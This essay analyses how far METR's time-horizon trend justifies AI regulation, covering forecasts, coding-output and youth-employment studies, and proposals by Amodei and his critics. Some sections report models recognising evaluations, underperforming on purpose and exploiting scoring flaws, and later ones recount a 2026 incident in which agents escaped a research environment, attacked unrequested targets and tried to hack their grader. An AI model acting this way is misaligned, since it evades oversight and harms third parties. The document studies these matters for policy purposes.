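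Suppose METR's times are right for four-minute tasks, about GPT-4's horizon in 2023, but five times too long for five-hour tasks. The true growth from four minutes to five hours would then be 15-fold instead of the measured 75-fold, and the doubling time would be about 209 days instead of 131. If the times for five-hour tasks were 18 times too long, the doubling time would be about 13 months. Witkin's objection could therefore move the date of a given milestone by years, but growth would still be exponential even in the worst case.

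*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the human times more formally by carrying their uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR ignores people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which went against Witkin's argument. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

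### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes

Even with perfect timing, longer tasks might not be harder for AI. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula is based on the assumption that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, shared by all the systems and fitted to the results.

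The curve was close to METR's straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was barely harder for an AI system than a two-minute one. The curve predicted results on held-back tasks better than METR's line did on all 12 measures. It made the most difference for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Part of the apparent progress while systems were in that range may therefore have been a small gain in ability that looked like a large gain in task length.

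Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential pattern. METR's formula does not use release dates, so it does not force newer systems to have longer horizons. They also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. The chart seems to mainly reflect skill at METR's tasks, and the hours on its axis seem to be a convenient but imperfect label. They warn that tasks longer than 30 hours might have another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one.

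### Why horizons might grow exponentially

The model used for the 32-step attack, in which every step must succeed, also explains part of this pattern. If a system has a constant chance *ε* of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, its chance of finishing a task of *t* minutes is (1 − *ε*)^*t*, which falls to 50% when *t* is about 0.69/*ε*. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the system can finish half the time, so a steady percentage fall in the error rate makes that length grow exponentially.

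However, the model is too simple. It implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. This is probably because systems do well on some tasks and fail at others regardless of their length, as GPT-5's results also suggest.

An account of the trend must also explain why errors keep falling. Newsroom America attributes much of the fall to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. This fits the November results, which showed strong progress on checkable tasks and weak progress on tasks needing judgement. It also means that METR's original tasks, which were all scored automatically, were the kind on which AI should improve fastest.

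Nobody knows how long this growth can last. *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing power. Ge and colleagues think growth has depended on a series of separate technologies. They proved that if several technologies each follow an S-curve and multiply one another's effects, total progress can keep rising rapidly until the last one levels off. Under their model, the exponential trend continues only while new breakthroughs arrive.

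### Testing the forecasts

The seven-month doubling time can be tested on systems released after the March 2025 paper. The table starts from the 56-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and projects that horizon forward at one doubling every 196 days. The measured values come from METR and are based on the original tasks.

| System | Released in 2025 | Predicted horizon (minutes) | Measured horizon (minutes) | METR's interval (minutes) |
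|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April | 67 | 94 | 48 to 165 |
| Grok 4 | July | 90 | 109 | 48 to 235 |
| GPT-5 | August | 100 | 138 | 68 to 281 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 144 | 173 | 81 to 411 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 147 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 |

Every prediction is within METR's interval, which is fairly good for nine months ahead, but all are too low. The consistent error suggests that growth had sped up, although all five measurements use the same tasks, so a fault in the tasks could have raised them all.

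The rival S-curve did much worse, although its average squared error was only 27 when Ge and colleagues fitted it to 15 leading systems in February 2026, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison favoured their curve, as they acknowledge, because they had chosen it to minimise squared errors in minutes, which depend almost entirely on the newest systems, while METR had minimised errors on a logarithmic scale.

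A logistic curve grows fastest at half its final height. Ge and colleagues' curve did so in June 2025, when newly released systems had horizons of 94 to 109 minutes, so the implied ceiling is between three and four hours. Seven weeks before the date on their paper, METR had published a figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but Ge and colleagues did not include that system. Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 in May. These figures come partly from the revised tasks, which favour newer systems, but that cannot explain why they exceed the ceiling by so much.

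Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It separates a system's basic ability from its ability to reason through a problem, and puts the turning point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. After that, reasoning could contribute at most about one more doubling. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, by which time METR's original series had ended. The exponential growth in METR's November update also counts against this model, but less decisively, because METR had changed the tasks.

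Even people who expected exponential growth predicted too little of it. On 14 January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median prediction of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Over the 13 months from Opus 4.5's release to the end of 2026, the horizon would grow to about 20 hours if it doubled every 196 days, and to about 40 hours if it doubled every 131 days. Her median was therefore closer to the older, slower trend of 196 days.

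Less than two months later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but Opus 4.6 had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had passed the bottom of her range.

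However, Opus 4.6 may not have been as far above the trend as it looked. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and a 131-day doubling time predicts a horizon of a little over seven hours for that date. When METR used only unpublished tasks, it estimated 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly what the trend predicted. The apparent jump above the trend came largely from a handful of published tasks.

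Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for very long tasks. One person has to do most one-hour tasks alone, but a team can divide a months-long project into smaller tasks. If AI systems can divide work in the same way, a system that reliably completes two-week tasks might handle much larger projects. Its horizon would then rise sharply without a matching increase in ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and real work

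Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the most natural comparison, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses a logistic curve to compare each system's ability with each benchmark's difficulty, much as METR does with tasks, but it does not convert the result into hours. The index rises in roughly a straight line, while METR's horizons rise exponentially. These patterns are consistent because a steady increase in *a* in METR's formula doubles the horizon at regular intervals.

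METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index both seem to speed up in 2024. Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, thinks an artefact of measurement may explain both, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence that progress accelerated. METR's shortest tasks are single actions that take a few seconds, while its longer ones require many actions in a row, so a small gain in reliability raises success on the longer tasks much more. As systems moved from the short tasks to the long ones, their measured progress would have sped up even if their ability was improving steadily. Epoch AI's index may have a similar artefact because many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and reasoning appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models.

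Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, but METR's January revision gives him some support, since changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. His objection is a good reason to doubt that two measures have independently confirmed the 2024 speed-up, but a much weaker reason to doubt the growth itself, which was under way well before then.

There is separate evidence of a later speed-up, but outsiders cannot check most of it. METR studied progress inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The case depends partly on systems that Anthropic has not released, because progress in public systems alone could be read as a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no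 other change of pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Records of real work are probably the most useful check, since they do not depend on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's type of curve to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon of less than an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling every three to five months. This is a rough calculation from one company's estimates, and the kind of work staff gave the agents may have changed.

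On this evidence, the horizon on real work is growing at a rate similar to METR's, but it is far shorter than Claude Mythos's 16 hours on METR's tasks in May. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is widening. In his analysis, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

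### Verdict on the five tests

| Test | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The measure stays the same | Mostly fails | METR changed its tasks twice in 2026, and an hour of human time does not always represent the same difficulty |
| The record is long relative to its noise | Passes for growth, uncertain for the speed-up | There are about 12 doublings in the record, but few systems since 2024 |
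| A known mechanism drives the change | Partly passes | Reinforcement learning explains rapid progress on checkable tasks, but not when it will stop |
| Independent measures agree | Partly passes | Other measures show rapid growth, but share a focus on programming and mathematics |
| The trend predicts new data | Passes, with forecasts too low | The exponential came close in 2025, while the simple S-curve failed within weeks |

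The chart is credible evidence that AI systems are improving quickly at computer work that a program can check, with a doubling time between three and seven months. It is much weaker evidence of how many hours of work a particular system can do. A rule that applied to any system with a 16-hour horizon would have been unworkable by May 2026, because METR could no longer measure reliably above that level, and leaving out a few published tasks could have changed which systems the rule covered.

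## From a trend in capability to a claim about harm

METR's chart can persuade a regulator that AI systems are getting better at computer work. A rule needs more justification than that, because its purpose is to prevent harm, and better scores lead to harm only if several other things happen, any of which might not.

### The five links

The table sets out the chain for one common worry, that AI will take office jobs from young people.

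| Link | What a regulator has to measure | Example for office jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test | Repeated results on a stable test | AI systems complete longer programming tasks |
| Ability in real conditions | Results of real work | Programmers with AI tools finish more software |
| Use by someone | Who uses the system, how much and for what | Firms use AI for work that juniors used to do |
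| Effect after defences respond | What changes once other people have adjusted | Firms hire fewer juniors, who do not find similar work elsewhere |
| Harm | How many people are worse off, and why | Young people earn less or stay unemployed because of AI |

"Defences" means anything people do that limits the effect. Against a cyberattack, they include security teams and software updates. In the labour market, they include workers changing occupations and firms finding new work for them.

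The same credible trend in capability is compatible with very different trends in harm, depending on how much growth each of the four steps in the chain passes on. Suppose a measure of capability grows tenfold. If each step passes on three-quarters of the growth it receives, measured on a logarithmic scale, harm grows by a factor of 10^(0.75^4), or about 2. If each step passes on only half, harm grows by about 15%. Steps can also amplify growth, as when an attack becomes cheap enough to be worth attempting. If each step passes on one and a quarter times the growth it receives, harm grows about 276-fold.

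Each step therefore needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki add that blocking one essential step in a route to harm reduces the risk from that route, though other routes may stay open. Knowing which step is strongest or weakest can help a government decide where to apply a rule.

Researchers can also start with the harm and work back to its cause. If they can count the harm, they do not need test scores to show that it exists, but they still have to show that AI caused it. The best studies of employment take roughly this approach, while the best studies of software start closer to capability.

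### Much more code, slightly more software

Programmers leave unusually detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active non-adopter, using the non-adopter's records from exactly a year earlier. A same-year comparison would have been less reliable because many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

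| Stage of production | Increase after adopting all the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 1,630% |
| Files changed | 290% |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 30% |

The increase shrinks at every stage, so someone who knew only that coding activity had nearly tripled would badly overestimate how much more software people were releasing.

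The 180% is the sum of three separate estimates: 36% for autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, 109% for agents that work alongside the programmer, and 34% for agents that work alone. The autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025, so no single group showed the full increase. Agents that work alone cannot issue a release, so they add nothing to the 30%.

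The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, which gives heavy weight to people who wrote very little before. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Weighting each quarter of developers by its earlier output puts the increase in total commits at roughly 70% instead of 109%. This may partly explain why *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a much smaller increase. It used a classifier to detect AI-written functions in the work of 160,097 developers, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised output by only 3.6%. That figure covers developers in general and probably reflects older tools.

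People tend to adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which could make any tool appear to increase output. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, appeared to increase them by about 23%. Even if that whole increase were due to busy periods, most of the increase measured for agents would remain.

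Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as reviewing code, and extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer. They fitted a formula to the autocomplete results. If the output of one stage grows by a factor *A*, the output of the next grows by

*G* = (0.75*A*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

When *A* is very large, the first term disappears and *G* is about 1.59, so an unlimited supply of code would increase the number of files changed by only about 59%. If we apply the formula at all five steps from lines of code to releases, releases increase by at most about 9%. The measured figure for autocomplete was 10%.

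Agents have done better than the formula predicts because they also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests, so the 30% is not a ceiling. The effect on commits rose sharply among the earliest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The data end before the much stronger models of late 2026.

Once software is finished, people still have to find it and use it. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications in four online stores and found that their number grew in three of the stores after mid-2025. However, total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share had almost no users. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The study does not establish which explanation is right, and it does not cover software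 that companies write for themselves.

For a regulator, this is good evidence about the second link and weak evidence about anything after it. It could justify requiring suppliers of critical software, such as the systems that run hospitals, to record who reviewed AI-written changes, since reviewers now receive many more of them. Because the study did not measure defects or security flaws, it would not justify limiting the tools. It also does not show that firms need fewer programmers. If human review limits output, firms might even want more people who can do it.

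### A gap among young American workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for the harm itself. Their records, from the American payroll company ADP, covered 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

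Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Since 0.89/1.10 is 0.81, young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. Only about half of this gap comes from the fall in exposed jobs, and the rest comes from growth in the others. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

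The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs; those already in such jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose them. Employment also fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. This is the best evidence in the study that AI is part of the cause, because there is no obvious reason why a general slump in office work would follow that pattern.

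Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom, and that reversal was complete by late 2022, so it does not explain the other 17.

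When an earlier version of the study appeared, Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed and suggested rising interest rates as an alternative cause. Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups almost unchanged, at about 18 points. Allowing for education halved the gap to 9, which is hard to interpret. The lower figure is better if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling, has hurt graduates' prospects. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate, and 18 is better.

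The gap also looks smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, and the survey figure could easily be zero. The two sources gave very similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differed mostly in education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs did better than others in the survey data. Recent changes to the survey's weights may explain some of the difference. Until somebody resolves it, the 19% should not be applied to the whole American economy.

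### Why Canada and France look different

Statistics Canada classified jobs in much the same way and found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, it used national labour force surveys up to August 2026. Among people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace. The agency's previous study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew regardless of exposure.

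France so far has more evidence about AI use than about harm from it. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey from early 2026, in which 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI. Only 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all the firms, had seen productivity gains. Firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), DG Trésor, part of the French finance ministry, finds an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers but concludes that nobody can yet determine the total effect. It also warns that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

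| Source | Who or what it covers | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 at ADP's client firms | Number employed | 19% behind in exposed jobs |
| Statistics Canada, as reported by Head Topics | People aged 15 to 29 across Canada | Hiring rate | Fell less in exposed jobs |
| Genre and Parpais | About 7,000 French firms | Use of AI and expected effects | Wide use, few gains so far, some job losses expected |

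These results conflict less than the headlines about them do. The American gap was about 18 points for people aged 22 to 25 but only 5 for those aged 26 to 30, so combining everyone aged 15 to 29 into one group could hide most of it. A small change in a hiring rate can also accompany a large change in employment. If a firm's monthly hiring fell by 0.2% of its workforce and departures did not change, it would be about 8% smaller after 43 months, the period the American study covers.

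The larger problem is that exposure measures what an AI system could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses one. Exposed jobs are also mostly desk jobs, many of them for graduates and many suitable for remote work. Sorting jobs by exposure therefore picks up anything else that affects desk jobs, and that differs between countries. Canada, for example, has had American tariffs and large swings in immigration. Its hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs was above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people, so its later fall from 2.5% to 1.9% may not be an effect of AI.

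Other American research suggests that AI is at most a secondary cause of youth unemployment. Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis* describes a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study that attributed 2.9 points of the rise in youth unemployment since April 2023 to a shortage of openings and 1.1 points to employers' shift towards AI-related roles and specialised skills. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports a paper from the research network CESifo that found no statistically significant effect on graduates and suggested that earlier work may have mistaken the effects of remote working for those of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for remote work, their estimate fell only from 18 points to 15.

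A ban on replacing staff with AI would be a poor response to this evidence, because the American gap comes from people firms never hired. A rule about dismissals would prevent very little of the harm, so *e* in the action threshold would be close to zero. A temporary subsidy for hiring and training people in their early twenties is easier to defend in the United States, because it would help even if AI were a minor cause. In Canada, where hiring fell more in the less exposed jobs, a subsidy limited to exposed occupations would miss many of the people affected. The French figures support little beyond collecting better data on whom firms hire.

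It is also safer for governments to wait for evidence about effects on work than about some other risks. Sarma and colleagues recommend timing each policy according to the kind of evidence that suits it. They think workforce policy can respond to effects already seen in the labour market, whereas safety and security measures should follow changes in capability. This is sensible because a government can still help people who have lost a year of work, but it cannot undo a mass-casualty attack. The hardest rules to justify are therefore those that must rely on evidence from the top of the chain, where test results matter most.

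### When the test shapes the result

Firms can adapt to the tests they undergo, a problem that mostly doesn't affect payroll records. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this a measurement trap, in which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In 2015, American regulators learned that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. An AI developer could do something similar on purpose, or it could happen unintentionally if training rewards whatever behaviour scores well.

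The article goes too far when it claims that AI models adapt while evaluators are still testing them. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, and the adaptation happens when a developer uses the results to train the next version. This matters to regulators because they can require developers to keep certain tests out of training. Some tests will still get in by accident. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data mistakenly included several standard benchmarks.

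Issues in Science and Technology lists some signs that a test is losing its value. Scores may reach the maximum abruptly, the best systems may become hard to tell apart, or benchmark gains may stop matching real-world results. The last sign is ambiguous because it can appear without any cheating. In the GitHub study, coding activity and software releases diverged because people were a bottleneck. A regulator who sees such a gap should look for the stage where the gains disappear before blaming the test.

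Adapting to a test can make AI look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures. A developer that trains for a hacking benchmark may make its model look more capable than it is, which overstates the risk. If it trains for a test of whether the model refuses to help criminals, the model may look safer than it is. Combining the two scores into a single index would hide both errors, which supports the article's advice to keep several separate measures.

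### Models that recognise tests or underperform

According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. However, exploiting loopholes usually makes a model look more capable than it is, because a model that finds a flaw in the scoring can pass without doing the task. The same set of results can therefore overstate what a model can do on some tasks and understate it on others.

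Suppose a model completes 16% of a set of coding tasks when testers present them as ordinary programming, but only 10% of matched tasks when testers present them as a safety evaluation.

A difference of six percentage points could matter a great deal to a trend. The odds of success at 16% are about 1.7 times the odds at 10%. On METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5, that difference corresponds to about 1.3 doublings of the time horizon. If a model underperformed to the same degree on METR's tasks, its measured horizon would be about 60% too short, and at recent growth rates the chart would be six to nine months behind. That delay could take up much of the time a legislature has to pass a rule.

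Regulators can look for such a gap by running each important test under several descriptions and using the best score as the estimate of ability. To detect a model that underperforms equally under all of them, they need evidence from outside the test, such as what the model achieves for paying customers. This evidence is scarce. Issues in Science and Technology cites a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it.

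### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can mislead even when the data behind it are sound, because forecasts shape what they predict. Sarma and colleagues list this effect among the limitations of AI forecasting. A forecast of rapid progress may attract the investment that makes it come true, and a warning may lead people to prevent the harm, as probably happened with Ebola in 2014.

A widely believed forecast that AI will reduce hiring could help cause the reduction. Suppose 10% of firms would cut junior hiring because of AI regardless of any forecast, and another 3% would do so for every 10 percentage points in the forecast share of firms making cuts. A forecast of 10% would then lead to cuts at 13% of firms. Only a forecast of 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14%, would be exactly right. The forecaster would look very accurate, though the forecast would have caused nearly a third of the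 cuts. French firms already expect AI to reduce employment, and some may stop recruiting before the technology can do the work.

To limit this problem, forecasters can make conditional predictions, such as what will happen to hiring with a subsidy and without one. Sarma and colleagues recommend them for a related reason: officials who know only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether their decision would change that chance.

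### Which errors a regulator can correct

| Fault | Direction of the error | What a regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions leak into training data | Overstates ability | Keep questions private and replace them often |
| A model exploits a flaw in the scoring | Overstates ability | Have people inspect a sample of the passes |
| Nobody measures the human bottlenecks | Overstates the effect | Measure finished output as well as activity |
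| A developer trains a model to pass a safety test | Understates risk | Use outside testers and unfamiliar tests |
| A model recognises a test and behaves better | Understates risk | Compare test results with records of real use |
| A model underperforms | Understates ability | Vary the description of the task and use the best score |
| Exposure to AI coincides with other changes | Either | Compare employers that use AI with similar ones that do not |
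| A forecast changes people's behaviour | Either | Ask for conditional forecasts |

Errors that overstate a model's ability are generally easier to correct than errors that understate it, because a tester can examine a success. The tester can read the code to see whether the model really solved the problem, or try the model on fresh questions. Sarma and colleagues favour tests with new questions every month, run by organisations outside the leading laboratories. A failure gives a tester less to examine, because a model that cannot do a task may produce the same result as one that could have done it but did not.

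Comparing employers that use AI with those that do not is also difficult. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not make the comparison because ADP had removed the firms' names, and they point out that firms that adopt AI differ from others in ways that may affect hiring. A government could get better evidence by introducing a hiring subsidy or training scheme in some regions before others and comparing the results.

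The errors in the table will not reliably cancel out. Leaked questions might raise a model's score by more or less than underperformance lowers it, and either effect could change with the next model. A regulator should therefore treat a dangerous ability as real once testers have verified a single success, but require much more than a series of failures before concluding that it is absent. For the later links, the regulator should instead be cautious about assuming harm, because a verified ability is not evidence that anybody has used it to do harm.

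## Turning a trend into a targeted rule

A regulator who trusts a trend in capability but is unsure how much harm will follow can design a rule that allows for that doubt. One option is to require developers to disclose what they know now and postpone binding limits until the evidence improves. Another is to set in advance an observable condition that triggers a review or brings a rule into force. A third is to adopt only measures that would be worthwhile whether the trend continues or stops. All three had advocates in the AI debates of 2025 and 2026.

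### Disclosure first

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, first argued for disclosure rules and later for going well beyond them. In June 2025, he criticised a Republican proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years as too blunt and asked for a national transparency standard instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The standard would have required developers of powerful models to adopt testing policies and publish how they planned to test for risks to national security. The leading companies already did this voluntarily, but he thought they might have less reason to continue as their models became more powerful.

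Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, and in early 2026 it supported an Illinois bill, SB 315. Such laws impose light duties. In the AI governance essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that the state laws mostly require documents that frontier developers were already producing.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) explains why he at first wanted only disclosure rules. In 2023 and 2024 he already thought that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, but he could not tell what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety framework, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up nearly all the compliance work while the framework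 omitted some of the largest risks. A statute is also harder to revise than a company's framework. He therefore wanted disclosure to supply the evidence for narrower laws later, much as Casper and colleagues wanted process rules before substantive ones.

### The evidence that changed

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here". He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. A companion page with the same title, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and limits the requirement to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

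Amodei's main new evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic says found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The trend itself had not changed his mind, since he writes that people at Anthropic had long seen where the exponential was heading. They had struggled to convince policymakers who looked only at what AI could do at the time. An ability that a model has already demonstrated is harder to dismiss than an extrapolation.

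However, it demonstrated only one of the four risks. He says that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind, so the evidence for those is still partly a forecast. A legislature could reasonably treat the two parts of his proposal differently. Testing for all four risks mostly produces information, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it. The power to block a model is more disruptive, and the case for it was strongest for cyberattacks.

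### From testing to slowing down

Three months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI systems. The first was a trend. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an event in July, when OpenAI's agents had broken out of a research environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

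He used the trend to judge what the event meant. The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he feared that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. This is an extrapolation from one incident and a recent acceleration, so it is much less certain than the claim that the break-in happened.

The incident also exposed a gap in his June plan, because a power to block a model's release would not have stopped agents that escaped during an evaluation. His September plan began with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this at once. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation to require such evaluators. His other proposals, listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, include risk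 assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop the next one.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to shut out its competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Sacks says Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily follow. He argues that a testing agency, which he compares to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would keep models waiting for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

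Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and pointed to the exemptions. These protect new start-ups, but they protect middle-sized rivals less. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, so a company a hundredth of its size would be over the $500 million threshold. If testing cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but 10% of the revenue of a company at the threshold. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, adds that start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the burden of such laws. A government could reduce the problem by paying for the tests or charging developers in proportion to revenue.

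Kahn answers Sacks with the example of San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This is a fair reply to the claim that regulation always ends competition, but a restaurant does not need approval for each new dish. Sacks's complaint about queues for approval is stronger, and a law can address it by giving the testers a deadline.

Other critics share the suspicion of Anthropic's motives but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition can make the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. Anthropic's stake in the outcome is a good reason to let somebody else set the thresholds.

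### Whether disclosure came too late

Amodei worried in June that governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. If Congress had agreed to his testing law that month, the law would take effect in December 2027, assuming a policy lag of 18 months. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best systems would score about 21 points higher by the time the law took effect. That is twice the gap between o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model of September 2024, and o3, its leading model of April 2025.

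Some members of Congress think even his later proposals fall short. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban AI that improves itself and to make developers criminally liable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Disclosure laws can also reveal a risk without requiring anyone to act on it. Winter and Bullock observe that a company could probably have legally released a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the public without warning.

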